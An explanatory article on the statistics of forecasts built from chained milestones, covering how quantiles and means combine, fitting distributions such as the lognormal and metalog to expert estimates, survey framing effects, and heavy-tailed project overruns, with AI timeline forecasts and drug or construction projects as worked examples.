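# Arithmetic errors in forecasts built from a sequence of milestones

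## What a chained forecast is and the statistics it uses

A chained forecast predicts a distant event by estimating the stages that lead to it and combining the estimates. For example, drug companies estimate a new compound's chance of approval from its chance of passing each round of trials, and project planners estimate an opening date from the time each job on site will take. A milestone is a recognisable point along the way, such as the end of a trial. A stage runs from one milestone to the next and has a duration, a chance of success, or both.

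Forecasts of advanced AI often take this form. In *Takeoff Forecast*, Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025) asked how long it would take to get from an AI system that does the coding work of the best human programmers, only faster and more cheaply, to artificial superintelligence, a system far better than the best human at every cognitive task. They placed two milestones in between and estimated each of the three resulting stages separately. AI Futures (2025) replaced the forecast with a new model that December, but the original is still a good example of the arithmetic because it lists its inputs stage by stage.

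Chained forecasts mostly combine stages by adding and multiplying. The durations of stages that follow one another are added, and if stages can fail, their chances of success are multiplied. Each chance must be a conditional probability, meaning the chance that the stage succeeds given that all the earlier ones did. Suppose a compound has a 60% chance of passing its first trial, a 50% chance of passing the second if it passed the first, and an 80% chance of passing the third if it passed both. Its chance of passing all three is 0.6 × 0.5 × 0.8, or 24%.

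The argument for splitting an event into parts is that people often know more about the parts than they can apply to the whole. MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tested this in *Judgmental Decomposition* with 280 people and ten quantities from almanacs. Some participants guessed each quantity directly, and others estimated components that the experimenters then multiplied together. Direct guesses at the world's yearly wheat harvest were typically wrong by a factor of 46, and guesses built from components by a factor of 7. Splitting improved estimates for five of the six very large quantities but worsened them for three of the four small ones. For yearly immigration from Argentina to the United States, the typical error rose from a factor of 5 to a factor of 47, and the components were no easier to guess than the answer. Errors in the same direction also compound, so two components that are each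 20% too high give a product that is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44).

The experiment used almanac facts rather than timelines and involved only multiplication, so the size of the benefit is weak evidence about forecasts of AI or drug development. The more general lesson is that splitting a forecast into stages helps when the stages are easier to judge than the final event. If a forecaster knows no more about the second stage than about the final event, splitting only adds chances for arithmetic errors.

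### Describing one stage

A usable estimate for each stage has to be a probability distribution, or at least a few points on one. *Wisdom/Madness of Crowds and Perils of Point Forecasts* (Cooke, 2026) compared a large set of expert forecasts with actual outcomes. The experts' single-number forecasts varied widely, and their errors looked very fat-tailed, meaning that enormous misses were far more common than they would be under a bell curve.

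Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2018), in *Time Predictions*, explain the basic statistics with an imagined record of 1,000 drives from home to work. The most common driving time, about 30 minutes, is the mode, or most likely value. Half the drives take less than 37 minutes, which is the median. The mean, which is the total driving time divided by 1,000, is about 40 minutes. Nine drives in ten take less than 55 minutes, so 55 minutes is the 90th percentile. A percentile, also called a quantile, is a value that a quantity falls below with a stated probability. The median is the 50th percentile, and the range from the 10th percentile to the 90th is an 80% interval.

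The cumulative distribution function, or CDF, contains all the quantiles. For each driving time, it gives the share of drives that are over by then, which is about 0.3 at 30 minutes, 0.5 at 37 and 0.9 at 55. For a milestone, the CDF gives the probability that the event has happened by each date. Cost analysts call this curve an S curve because of its shape, and they read budgets off it. *Conducting a Cost Risk and Uncertainty Analysis*, guidance from GAO, the audit agency of the US Congress, gives an example in which a budget of $825,000 has a 40% chance of covering a programme's cost and one of $1,096,000 has a 70% chance.

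The mode, median and mean of the driving times differ because the distribution is skewed to the right, with a long tail of slow days and no matching tail of fast ones. No drive can take less than zero minutes, while a blocked road can add an hour. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen remark that they have yet to see a distribution of time spent on a task that is strongly skewed to the left. Even in this mild case, a driver who allows the "most likely" 30 minutes will be late about seven days in ten.

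### The lognormal distribution and a chain of three stages

Forecasters who want a right-skewed curve for a duration very often use the lognormal distribution. A quantity is lognormal if its logarithm follows the normal distribution, the symmetric bell curve. The symmetry then applies to ratios instead of differences, so a stage with a lognormal duration is as likely to take more than three times its median as less than a third of it. The distribution's two parameters, μ and σ, are the mean and standard deviation of the logarithm. A larger σ makes the distribution wider and more skewed.

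A stage might have a 10th percentile of 8 months, a median of 2 years and a 90th percentile of 6 years. Six years is three times the median and 8 months is a third of it, so a lognormal distribution can match all three percentiles. With time in years, μ is ln 2, about 0.693. The 90th percentile of a normal distribution is 1.2816 standard deviations above its mean, so σ is ln(6/2) divided by 1.2816, about 0.857. The distribution's other statistics can be calculated from μ and σ.

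| Statistic | Formula | Value for this stage |
|---|---|---|
| Mode | e^(μ − σ²) | about 11½ months |
| Median | e^μ | 2 years |
| Mean | e^(μ + σ²/2) | about 2.9 years |
| Quantile at probability p | e^(μ + σz) | 8 months at 10%, 6 years at 90% |

In the last row, z is the standard normal quantile at the same probability, which is −1.2816 at 10%, 0 at 50% and 1.2816 at 90%.

The "typical" length of the same stage is therefore just under one year, two years or nearly three, depending on whether "typical" means the mode, the median or the mean. The mean is well above the median because a few such stages take very long. About 3% run past ten years, and roughly two in three finish before the mean.

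Suppose three of these stages run in sequence, each starting when the one before it ends. The forecast should give the time by which there is an even chance that all three are over, and the time by which it is 90% likely. Adding the three medians gives 6 years, and adding the three 90th percentiles gives 18. These sums are the chain's median and 90th percentile only if those statistics can be added across stages.

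### What adds and what does not

The mean of a total is the sum of the means of its parts, whatever the shapes of their distributions and even if the parts affect one another. Medians and other quantiles generally do not add this way, and most errors in chained forecasts of duration come from treating them as if they did.

In *Why software projects take longer than you think*, Bernhardsson (2019) imagines a task that takes half a week, one week or two weeks with equal probability. Its median is 1 week and its mean is 7/6 of a week, about 1.17. If two such tasks are independent and done one after the other, there are nine equally likely totals: 1, 1.5, 1.5, 2, 2.5, 2.5, 3, 3 and 4 weeks. The mean total is 7/3 weeks, which equals the sum of the two means, but the median total is 2.5 weeks, while the two medians add up to only 2.

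Adding up most likely values can also understate the total. GAO's *Cost Risk Analysis Data and Methods* gives the example of a programme to buy 32 unmanned aircraft, with a minimum, a most likely and a maximum cost for each of seven elements, from the airframe to the software. The most likely costs add up to $2.47 billion for the fleet. An analysis that includes the ranges gives about a 15% chance that the programme costs that much or less, and a median cost of $2.61 billion.

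Medians do add in some cases, such as when the stages are independent and their distributions are symmetric, so that each median equals its mean. Durations rarely meet these conditions. In *When 2 + 2 should be 5*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen (2022) found that experienced professionals gave totals that were inconsistent with their own estimates for the individual tasks, and traced the inconsistency to simply adding estimates that can't be combined that way.

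No simple formula gives the quantiles of a sum of lognormals, so forecasters usually estimate them by Monte Carlo simulation. The simulation draws a random duration for each stage from that stage's distribution, adds the draws, records the total and repeats the process thousands of times. The median of the recorded totals estimates the chain's median, and the other quantiles are estimated from the same totals. In *Time Predictions*, Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen did this for a year of commuting, with 200 drives per year and 1,000 simulated years. The totals centred on about 8,000 minutes, which is 200 times the mean drive of 40 minutes. Adding 200 medians gives 7,400 minutes, and adding 200 modes gives 6,000, well below the lowest of the 1,000 simulated totals.

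That simulation treats each drive as independent, but the stages of a real project often aren't. Correlation measures how strongly one stage tends to run long when another does, on a scale from −1 to 1. Suppose that two stages each take either 1 year or 3 years, with equal chances. At a correlation of 0, both take 3 years one time in four. At a correlation of 1, they always take the same time, so both take 3 years half the time. The mean total is 4 years in either case, but the chance of a 6-year total is twice as high at a correlation of 1.

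### What to write down for each stage

Each number in a chained forecast needs a label naming the statistic it represents, because the people who supply the numbers may mean different things by them or not know which statistic they mean. Halkjelsvik and Jørgensen asked software developers to estimate the effort a programming task would take, then asked what their estimates meant. For 37%, the estimate was the effort needed if nothing went wrong. For 27% it was the most likely effort, for 9% it was a cautious figure that would very probably suffice, and for 5% it was the median. The remaining 22% did not know. Adding such a mix of estimates does not give the mean, the median or any other statistic of the total.

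The question must also specify whether time is counted from today or from the end of the previous stage. An expert who is asked "how long until the third milestone?" may well answer with the time from today, and adding that answer to the durations of the first two stages counts those stages twice. The milestones at either end of a stage need definitions precise enough for two people to agree on when each has been reached. *Elicitation for Modeling Transformative AI Risks* puts this step before collecting numbers from experts, because otherwise the respondents may be answering different questions. Kokotajlo and Lifland, for example, define their superhuman coder in detail. It must do coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's top coder, and 5% of the company's computing budget must be enough to run 30 times as many copies as the company has human researchers.

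A forecast may measure a stage in units other than calendar time. Kokotajlo and Lifland estimated that their first stage, if it takes any time at all, would take a median of 4 years of research by humans without AI help. In their simulation, where AI does much of the research, the same stage takes about 0.3 calendar years.

The record should also state what the estimate assumes has already happened. Kokotajlo and Lifland's median date for superintelligence was April 2028, assuming that the superhuman coder arrived in March 2027 and that the computing power used for training did not grow. That date is a forecast of the gap between two milestones, added to an assumed starting date, so it leaves out all the uncertainty about the start. Quoted without the condition, it looks like a forecast of when superintelligence will arrive.

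Finally, a lognormal rules out a stage that takes no time or never finishes, so each possibility needs its own entry. Kokotajlo and Lifland gave a 15% chance that their first stage would take zero years, because the first superhuman coder might already be a superhuman researcher. Including that chance lowers the stage's median from 4 years to about 3.4. Their 80% interval for superintelligence ran from June 2027 to some time after 2100, and an open upper end does not distinguish "very late" from "never". The distinction matters because the mean is the only statistic that always adds, and a stage with any chance of never finishing has no finite mean. Forecasters can add the means only after listing the chance of failure separately.

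The estimates for the three stages are 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles, in calendar time. The first stage is timed from today, and each later stage from the day the previous one ends. Each estimate assumes only that the earlier stages are over. No stage can take zero time or fail, and knowing how long one stage took does not help predict how long the next will take.

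## Turning two or three quantiles into a full distribution

Anyone simulating a stage from a 10th percentile, a median and a 90th percentile has to fill in the rest of the CDF, both between those points and beyond them. To draw a duration, a Monte Carlo simulation picks a random number between 0 and 1 and looks up the duration at that height on the CDF. If the number is 0.5, the duration is the median, which is 2 years for the example stage, but the forecaster hasn't given a duration for a number like 0.83.

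One draw in five falls below the 10th percentile or above the 90th. With three independent stages, 49% of simulated chains (1 − 0.8³) contain at least one such draw, so about half the totals depend on a part of the curve that nobody estimated. For the example stage, the common methods differ by about 10 percentage points between the stated quantiles and by more than a decade in the far tail.

### Joining the points

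The simplest method joins the stated points of the CDF with straight lines. For the example stage, the CDF is 50% at 2 years and 90% at 6, so the line between them rises by 10 percentage points a year and reaches 70% at 4 years. This makes all durations between 2 and 6 years equally likely, so the stage would be as likely to end in its third year as in its sixth. That is implausible for a right-skewed duration and puts the typical finish too late.

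Drawing the same lines on a logarithmic time scale, where distance represents ratios, removes much of this problem. Four years is twice the median and 6 years is three times it, so 4 years lies ln 2 / ln 3, or 63%, of the way from the median to the 90th percentile. The CDF at 4 years is 50% plus 63% of 40 percentage points, or about 75%.

Straight lines also meet at a corner, so on the ordinary scale the chance of finishing per year drops abruptly at the median, from 30 percentage points to 10. A smooth monotone curve avoids the corner by joining cubic curves with matching slopes, restricted so that the CDF never falls. (An ordinary cubic spline can dip, which would mean a negative probability.) The most common version, PCHIP, gives a 78% chance of finishing within 4 years. With only three points, however, the PCHIP curve is flat at 6 years, so the stage has almost no chance of ending around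 then, even though it has a 10% chance of ending later.

All these methods stop at the outermost quantiles, so the forecaster has to assume the shape of the tails. Extending the straight lines at their existing slopes takes the CDF to zero at 4 months and to 100% at 7 years. That rules out an eight-year stage, although the forecaster gave a one-in-ten chance of more than six years. On the log scale, the extended lines reach zero at 6 months and 100% at 7.9 years.

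The alternative is to choose a floor and a ceiling. A duration has a natural floor of zero but rarely a natural ceiling. With straight lines and a floor of zero, the stage's mean is 3.1 years if the ceiling is 12 years and 4.0 years if it is 30, though the three stated quantiles are the same.

### Fitting a family with two parameters

Choosing a family of distributions determines the tails as well as the middle. Two quantiles are enough to specify a lognormal, and the example stage's third quantile happens to fit the same curve. Four years is 0.81 standard deviations above the median on the log scale (ln 2 / 0.857), so the chance of finishing by then is 79%. The lognormal also gives a 1% chance of taking longer than 14.7 years. That figure depends on the choice of family, since another family could match the same three quantiles but have a very different tail.

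Most triples of answers do not line up so neatly, and no two-parameter family can match all of them. The gamma distribution, a right-skewed family often used for waiting times, fails on the example stage. A gamma curve that matches the median and the 90th percentile gives an 18% chance of finishing within 8 months, instead of the forecaster's 10%. One that matches the 10th percentile and the median has its 90th percentile at about 4½ years instead of 6.

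Fitting software picks a compromise by minimising a loss function, a formula that scores the misfit. Write p for the probability that the forecaster gave at a point and q for the fitted curve's probability there. The two usual choices are:

- Squared error adds up (p − q)² over the points.
- Log loss adds up −[p ln q + (1 − p) ln(1 − q)] over the points.

Squared error treats a gap of 10 percentage points as equally bad wherever it occurs. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) gives an example in which one AI researcher's answers made an event 90% likely within 150 years, but the gamma curve with the smallest squared error made it 99.98% likely. The odds rose from 9 to 1 to about 7,000 to 1, an odds ratio of 777. Squared error penalises this change the same as a move from 50% to 60%. Log loss penalises it more than 25 times as heavily as that move,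 because the fitted curve gives almost no probability to an outcome that the researcher's answers made 10% likely.

Fitting a gamma curve with log loss spreads the misfit across the three answers, so the curve doesn't match two perfectly and ignore the third. It still doesn't let the curve match all three, because a gamma has only two parameters. Anyone who fits a two-parameter family should therefore compare the fitted 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles with the original answers.

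### Families that pass through every point

Keelin (2016) introduced the metalog distributions to give forecasters more flexible shapes without a search for the best parameters. A metalog is a formula for the quantiles themselves. With three terms, the value at cumulative probability p is

a₁ + a₂L + a₃(p − 0.5)L, where L = ln(p/(1 − p)).

L is zero at the median, so a₁ is the median. The coefficient a₂ controls the width and a₃ the skew. Three stated quantiles give three linear equations, which a spreadsheet can solve directly for the coefficients. Forecasters who have more quantiles can add more terms.

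The formula matches all three quantiles when applied directly to the example stage, but it gives a 1.5% chance of a negative duration. Keelin's system includes a version with a lower bound, which applies the same formula to the logarithm of the duration. The example stage is symmetric on the log scale, so a₃ is zero. The other coefficients are a₁ = ln 2 and a₂ = ½, which gives a CDF of t²/(t² + 4), with t in years. The probability that the stage takes 4 years or less is therefore 16/20, or 80%.

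The table compares the methods on the same three quantiles. The two rows for straight lines extend the outermost lines until they reach 0% and 100%.

| Method | Chance of finishing within 4 years | 99th percentile | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight lines | 70% | 6.9 years | 2.8 years |
| Straight lines on a log scale | 75% | 7.7 years | 2.7 years |
| Smooth monotone curve | 78% | depends on an added end point | depends on an added end point |
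| Lognormal | 79% | 14.7 years | 2.9 years |
| Metalog with a lower bound of zero | 80% | 19.9 years | 3.1 years |

A three-term metalog cannot match every set of three quantiles. For a 10th, 50th and 90th percentile, the median has to lie between about one sixth and five sixths of the way from the low value to the high one, measured on the log scale if the metalog has a lower bound. Answers of 1 year, 14 months and 10 years fall outside those limits, and the formula then produces a curve that doubles back on itself. Adamczewski knew of no three-parameter family that can match every set of three points. He used his own distributions, built by interpolation, which can. He published the fitted curves, but the mathematics behind them is proprietary.

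Matching the stated quantiles exactly is not always an improvement. Adamczewski accepts that it may be right to override them if there is a good theoretical reason to use a particular family of distributions. SAS's *What is the metalog distribution?* (2023) recommends the metalog when the process behind the data is unknown, as it is for most stages of a technology forecast. But forecasters' answers are often rough, and a curve that passes exactly through 1 year, 18 months and 10 years may reproduce a hasty guess. Such an odd shape is a reason to ask the forecaster again before fitting anything.

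### Poor fits in a survey of AI researchers

The respondent with the 777-fold error took part in the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI, which surveyed researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. One question asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. AI Impacts, which ran the survey, fitted a gamma curve to each of 1,714 responses and averaged the curves. The averaged curve reached a 50% probability in 2047. That date reflects opinion in autumn 2023 and is used here only to illustrate the arithmetic.

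Adamczewski refitted the responses and found that the typical gamma fit was acceptable but that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. In the worst cases, the curve went exactly through two of a respondent's answers and missed the third, which was always the 10% or the 90% answer. He then tried log loss, other standard families of distributions, and curves of his own that matched the answers exactly, but the average curve barely changed under any of them.

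Exact-matching curves barely affect the result, but other choices change it much more. The survey had also asked when machines would be able to carry out every occupation, which should be nearly the same question. The original analysis put the 50% date for that at 2116, 69 years later than for tasks. Adamczewski pooled the two questions and took the median probability in each year instead of the mean, and his combined curve reaches 50% in 2073. He is confident that exact-matching curves are an improvement but has very little confidence in taking medians, which affects the result a lot.

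Adamczewski admits that he does not fully understand why the poor fits had so little effect on the average. Part of the reason is that most fits were reasonable. Each response also has little weight in the average. The respondent whose 90% became 99.98% shifted the average at 150 years by a 1,714th of 10 percentage points, or about 0.006 points. The arithmetic mean is also insensitive to extreme probabilities. Adamczewski points out that the mean of 1% and 10% is 5.5%, and replacing the 1% with 0.1% only lowers it to 5.05%. Errors that all went in the same direction and affected moderate probabilities would still shift the average, so the small effect in this survey does not show that fitting never matters.

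A chain built from one person's estimates has no such protection, because there are no other respondents to help offset an error in the fitted curves. Suppose this respondent had given three independent stages, each with a 10% chance of running past its 90th percentile. The chance that at least one stage does so is 27%. If the fitted curves cut each 10% to one in 7,000, that chance falls to about 0.04%. The simulation then has practically no long delays, and the 90th percentile of the total comes out much too early. Using the same family and loss function for every stage tends to repeat the error.

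Averaging the respondents' quantiles before fitting a curve does not solve the problem. In the survey, the median estimate of the number of years until every occupation had a 50% chance of being automatable was 70, but the mean was about 784,000 because a few respondents entered enormous numbers.

### Asking for years or for probabilities

The survey also shows that the points people give on a distribution depend on how the question is asked. Half the respondents gave the number of years until an event became 10%, 50% and 90% likely (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half gave the probability that the event would happen within a set number of years (the fixed-years framing). If people had a settled CDF in mind, the two groups' answers would fit similar curves.

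Respondents' forecasts appeared to depend on whether they were asked for a date or a probability. For machines that can do every task, the median answer to "when is it 50% likely?" was 20 years. But when respondents were asked for probabilities, the median was only 30% within 20 years and 50% within 40 years. The gap was similar for a single job, the retail salesperson. Asked how likely automation was by 2043, the median respondent said 50%. Asked for the year in which it became 50% likely, about 85% of respondents named 2043 or earlier. Adamczewski notes that fixed-years questions, which ask for the probability by a given time, have led to later forecasts throughout the survey's history.

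For the question about tasks, the choice of framing changed the median time by a factor of two, far more than any choice of curve changed the average. In a chain, doubling the length of every stage doubles every quantile of the total. If some stage lengths come from questions that ask for years and others from questions that ask for probabilities, the differences between them may partly reflect the wording.

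Neither framing is known to be more accurate, but fixed-years questions can make curve fitting harder because people often answer 0% or 100%. More than a quarter of respondents gave a 100% chance that retail sales would be automatable by 2073. An answer of 100% does not locate a quantile, and no lognormal or gamma curve can match it. A forecaster who has time can ask the same person both kinds of question, show them the two sets of points and have them resolve the difference.

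### The mean from three quantiles

A forecaster who needs only the mean of each stage can estimate it without fitting a curve, by adding 0.3 times the 10th percentile, 0.4 times the median and 0.3 times the 90th percentile. Roy Swanson proposed this rule in a 1972 internal memo at the oil company Exxon, as a way to estimate reserves. For the example stage, it gives 0.3 × ⅔ + 0.4 × 2 + 0.3 × 6, or 2.8 years, against an exact lognormal mean of 2.9. Since means add, the estimate for three such stages is 8.4 years, against an exact 8.7.

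Keefer and Bodily's *Three-Point Approximations for Continuous Random Variables* (1983) compared Swanson's rule with other approximations on 78 bounded distributions of various shapes. Its estimate of the mean was off by 0.05% on average. A related rule, which gives a weight of 0.63 to the median and 0.185 to each of the 5th and 95th percentiles, was off by 0.02%. The classic project-planning formula, which combines the minimum, the most likely value and the maximum, was off by 42%. Much of that difference comes from the inputs, since the minimum and maximum can lie in regions with almost no probability.

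Swanson's rule is less accurate for strongly skewed distributions. In Keefer and Bodily's figures for lognormals, its estimate is about 3% below the true mean at a σ of 0.86, the value for the example stage, and 19% below at a σ of 1.5. *Discretization, Simulation, and Swanson's (Inaccurate) Mean* (Bickel, Lake and Lehman, 2011) reports underestimates of up to 45% for the very skewed distributions that geologists use for oil field sizes. For a lognormal, the underestimate reaches 45% when the 90th percentile is about 14 times the median.

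Bickel and his co-authors also give a simple repair for lognormals, applying the weights to the logarithms of the quantiles. For the example stage, the weighted mean of the logarithms is ln 2 and their variance is 0.6 × (ln 3)², or 0.724. The lognormal formula then gives a mean of 2 × e^0.362, or 2.87 years, within 1% of the exact value. The repair assumes that the stage is lognormal. If the metalog in the table is closer to the truth, the mean is 3.1 years, and the estimates with and without the repair are both too low.

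The three weights are reasonable for checking the mean of a moderately skewed stage, but calculating the 90th percentile of a chain requires full curves. Treating the weights as a distribution, with a 30% chance of 8 months, a 40% chance of 2 years and a 30% chance of 6 years, makes a stage of more than 6 years impossible. It also gives a standard deviation of 2.2 years instead of 3.0, so the variance (the square of the standard deviation) is too low by almost half. Hammond and Bickel (2013), in *Reexamining Discrete Approximations to Continuous Distributions*, tested such shortcuts on about 2,800 distributions and found that they tended to understate both the mean and the variance when at least one tail was unbounded, as the upper tail of a duration usually is.

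### How current panels collect quantiles

Panels ask for few quantiles because each one takes effort. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and skilled forecasters. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) reports that experts spent a median of 44 minutes per survey in the first three rounds. Asking for nine quantiles per question would leave room for far fewer questions.

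For distant events, the panel asks separately whether something will happen and when. In spring 2026 it asked about artificial general intelligence, defined roughly as a commercial system that outperforms strong professionals at nearly all non-physical work at no more than five times the cost. Panellists first gave the probability that most of the panel would agree before 2100 that such a system existed (Forecasting Research Institute, *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, 2026). Then, assuming that this would happen before 2100, they gave the years by which it would be 25%, 50% and 75% likely. The experts' median answers were 80% for the probability and 2039, 2050 and 2065 for the years.

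The years cannot go into a chain without the 80%. For someone who gave exactly the median answers, the chance is 0.8 × 25%, or 20%, by 2039, then 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. The overall chance passes 50% in about 2057, and the 2050 in the published summary is the median only if the event happens this century. (These products describe one imaginary expert. The median of the panel's individual products could be somewhat different.)

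The condition also limits which curves are suitable. All the conditional probability must fall before 2100, but a lognormal measured from 2026 that matches the median and the 75th percentile puts about 6% of it later. A curve with an upper bound at 2100, such as the bounded form of the metalog, avoids this problem. The choice of curve matters more here than with a 10th and a 90th percentile, because half of all random draws fall outside the middle 50%.

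Some surveys divide the future into scenarios instead. In *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) asked economists and other groups for the probabilities of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030, for economic forecasts under each, and for overall forecasts. The same approach suits a stage that could go in two very different ways. Suppose a stage will take about 1 year if existing methods work and about 9 years if they don't, and the two cases are equally likely. A single smooth curve through three quantiles would probably put a good deal of probability around 5 years, where the forecaster expects almost none. Averaging the medians of the two cases would also give 5 years. It is better to fit a separate curve for each case and average the two curves' probabilities at each date.

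## Choosing a distribution family for each stage

The three families below all match the example stage's median of 2 years and 90th percentile of 6 years, but they differ in the tail, the mean and the chance of finishing almost immediately.

| Family | Chance of finishing within 3 months | Mean | 99th percentile | 99.9th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weibull | 7% | 2.7 years | 11 years | 16 years |
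| Lognormal | 0.8% | 2.9 years | 15 years | 28 years |
| Log-logistic | 1.5% | 3.1 years | 20 years | 63 years |

Between the matched quantiles the choice hardly matters. The chance of finishing within 4 years is 77%, 79% or 80%. Past the 90th percentile the curves separate quickly, and by the 99.9th the longest answer is four times the shortest. The Weibull also differs at the early end. It gives a 19% chance of finishing within 8 months, where the forecaster said 10%, so it suits only a forecaster who is unsure of that figure. (The log-logistic is the same curve as the metalog with a lower bound of zero, which matched all three quantiles.)

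### What each family assumes about the work

An exponential distribution describes waiting for an event that is equally likely to happen in any month, such as a chance discovery. After five years without the event, the expected remaining wait is the same as on the first day. The family has only one parameter, so a median of 2 years implies a 90th percentile of 6.6 years. A gamma distribution suits a stage with a known number of similar hurdles, because it describes the total wait for several such events that happen one after another at the same rate.

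With a Weibull distribution, the chance of finishing soon can rise or fall as time passes. It rises if the shape parameter is above 1, for example when work accumulates towards a clear goal. It falls if the parameter is below 1, for example when easy problems are solved quickly and any problem still open after a few years is probably hard. The Weibull in the table has a shape parameter of 1.09, so it is close to an exponential distribution.

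A lognormal arises when many independent factors multiply. A short-staffed team might add 30% to a stage's duration, and a reusable tool might cut 20%. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, and a sum of many independent terms tends towards a normal distribution. The lognormal therefore suits large pieces of work in which no single factor dominates. *Bayesian-Monte Carlo Schedule Updating for Construction Digital Twins* (2026) uses it for building work because durations are never negative and skew to the right. These are reasons to reject the normal distribution, but not to prefer the lognormal to a gamma or a log-logistic.

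The log-logistic resembles the lognormal in the middle but has a power-law tail. Far into the tail, doubling the duration divides the chance of exceeding it by a fixed factor, which is 2^α for a tail exponent of α. The log-logistic in the table has an α of 2, so each doubling divides the chance by about 4. A Pareto distribution follows a power law from its minimum value upward, and the minimum is also its most likely value. This makes it a poor model of a whole stage, but it is often used for the tail. A power-law tail has infinite variance if α is 2 or less and an infinite mean if α is 1 or less. Such tails suit a stage in which one problem can set off others, or one that depends on an unproven approach.

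Triangular and PERT-beta distributions have a fixed minimum and maximum, with a most likely value in between. PERT-beta is the smooth curve behind the classic project-planning formula. Both suit a stage whose limits are set from outside, such as a public consultation that must close after 90 days. No triangular distribution of positive durations can match the example stage, because the 90th percentile of such a distribution is at most about 2.3 times its median. A planner who enters the stage's 10th and 90th percentiles as the limits rules out any stage longer than 6 years and any three-stage chain longer than 18 years. With independent lognormal stages, the chain has about a 5% chance of taking more than 18 years.

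If the process is unclear, the forecaster can imagine that the stage is already very late, still unfinished after 20 years. The median further wait is then about 1½ years under the Weibull, 4 years under the lognormal and 8 years under the log-logistic. A forecaster who would expect at least another decade needs a tail at least as heavy as the log-logistic's.

### How one stage can dominate the total

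A distribution has a heavy tail if the chance of exceeding a value falls more slowly than any exponential curve. The lognormal and log-logistic have heavy tails, but a Weibull with a shape parameter above 1 does not. When independent heavy-tailed quantities are added, the chance of a very large total is about the same as the chance that the largest single term is that large (Vazquez, 2022, *From subexponential distributions to black swan dominance*).

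Suppose two of the example stages took 30 years in total. They might have taken 15 years each, or the first might have taken 28 and the second 2. The uneven split is half as likely as the even one under the Weibull, about 9 times as likely under the lognormal, and 17 times as likely under the log-logistic.

The distribution families also differ in the slowest 1% of three-stage chains. With log-logistic stages, a single stage takes longer than the 99th percentile for the whole chain in about 70% of those cases. The share is about a third with lognormal stages and about 4% with Weibull stages. A forecaster who believes in heavy tails and cares about very late completion should therefore ask which stage could get stuck, and why, before refining median estimates.

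With bounded families, by contrast, a large total requires many stages to run somewhat late together, because no single stage can run disastrously late. When Vazquez added ten independent triangular variables, the total was almost exactly normal. He notes that the triangular distribution is the standard choice in construction risk analysis, and that software in the sector, including his own company's, has to offer it.

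### How real projects overrun

Most large data sets on overruns record the ratio of actual to estimated cost, and fewer record the same ratio for time. A forecaster can use these ratios to estimate the tail of a stage's distribution only by treating the forecast median for that stage as the estimate in the ratio.

Flyvbjerg and Budzier (2013), in *Why Your IT Project Might Be Riskier Than You Think*, reported that one IT project in six was an extreme outlier, with an average cost overrun of 200% and a schedule overrun of almost 70%. Flyvbjerg, Budzier and colleagues (2022), in *The Empirical Reality of IT Project Cost Overruns*, fitted a distribution to the tail of the cost overruns, using 4,677 projects with known costs. The median project came in on budget, but on average projects cost 1.8 times their estimates. According to the *Author's clarification* (2023), 1,870 projects went over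 budget, and 495 of those, or 11% of the whole sample, cost more than double their estimates.

Their fitted tails differ by type of overrun. (The paper gives exponents for the probability density, which are larger by 1 than the α used here.)

| Ratio of actual to estimated | Projects | Tail exponent α | Effect of doubling the ratio on the chance of exceeding it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost | 4,677 | 1.3 | divides it by 2.5 |
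| Effort | 158 | 1.6 | divides it by 3 |
| Schedule | 962 | 2.3 | divides it by 5 |

The schedule row is the relevant one for timelines, and its tail is much thinner than the cost tail. An α of 2.3 implies a finite mean and variance. It is also fairly close to the tail exponent of 2 for the log-logistic in the example, so a 99th percentile of 20 years is not absurd for a stage with a median of 2 years.

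In the same paper, Flyvbjerg and colleagues propose that dependencies between components cause the power-law tail. They simulated 5,000 IT projects with 300 components each, in which an overrun in one random component spread to every component that depended on it. The project totals had a power-law tail, although the initial overruns did not. They acknowledge that they have not tested this mechanism on real projects.

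Later work from the same group reports even heavier cost tails. *The Uniqueness of IT Cost Risk* (2025) compares 23 types of project and finds that IT is the only one with an α of 1 or less, which would mean an infinite average overrun. In *Towards a Theory of Modular Natives*, Flyvbjerg, Budzier and Christodoulou (2026) divided 11,011 projects into two groups. The 612 built from repeated standard units, such as solar farms and pipelines, had an α of 2.63, and all the others had an α of 0.97. But more than half of the others are IT projects, so 0.97 is a poor estimate for a dam or a railway. The four types classed as modular are also the four with the lowest average overruns, and the classification came after the ranking. Flyvbjerg and his colleagues call for replication with new data.

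Construction data give more support to the lognormal. *Modeling activity times by the Parkinson distribution with a lognormal core* (Trietsch, Mazmanyan and colleagues, 2012) recommends it on theoretical and empirical grounds, once the analysis allows for rounding and for workers who finish early without reporting it. These unreported early finishes make the shortest durations in raw records unreliable. *Emerge of scaling in project schedules* (Vazquez, 2023) also found that a lognormal described delays to individual activities better than triangular or beta curves did. The lognormal's σ was 1.20, compared with 0.857 for the example stage. However, the planned durations in the paper's 118 construction schedules had a power-law tail with an α of about 1.5.

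### Objections to power-law fits

In *Power-law distributions in empirical data*, Clauset, Shalizi and Newman (2007) tested 24 data sets that other researchers had thought might follow power laws, from earthquakes to book sales. Seventeen were consistent with a power law. They found the power law truly convincing in only one, the frequency of words in English text, because some alternative was still plausible in the rest. They could rule out the lognormal in only one data set. The lognormal and the power law are nearly equal over realistic ranges, but their predictions for rare events can differ enormously. In *Critical Truths About Power Laws*, Stumpf and Porter conclude that most reported power laws lack statistical support.

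*Quantifying resilience for distribution system customers with SALEDI* (2026), a study of power cuts, compared Pareto and lognormal tails and found too little evidence to prefer either.

The 2022 study of IT projects followed the procedure that Clauset and colleagues recommend. Its tests rejected a lognormal for the cost tail but not a power law, and a direct comparison favoured the power law. However, that comparison covered every project over budget, while the final power law describes only those that cost more than double their estimate. The exponent also depends heavily on where one chooses to start the tail. It is 2.2 for all overruns, 1.3 above double the estimate, and below 1 for most starting points between 7 and 19 times the estimate. A lognormal tail would get steeper further out, so this drop is evidence against a lognormal. It is also evidence against any single power law, and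 it makes the conclusion that the mean is infinite fragile.

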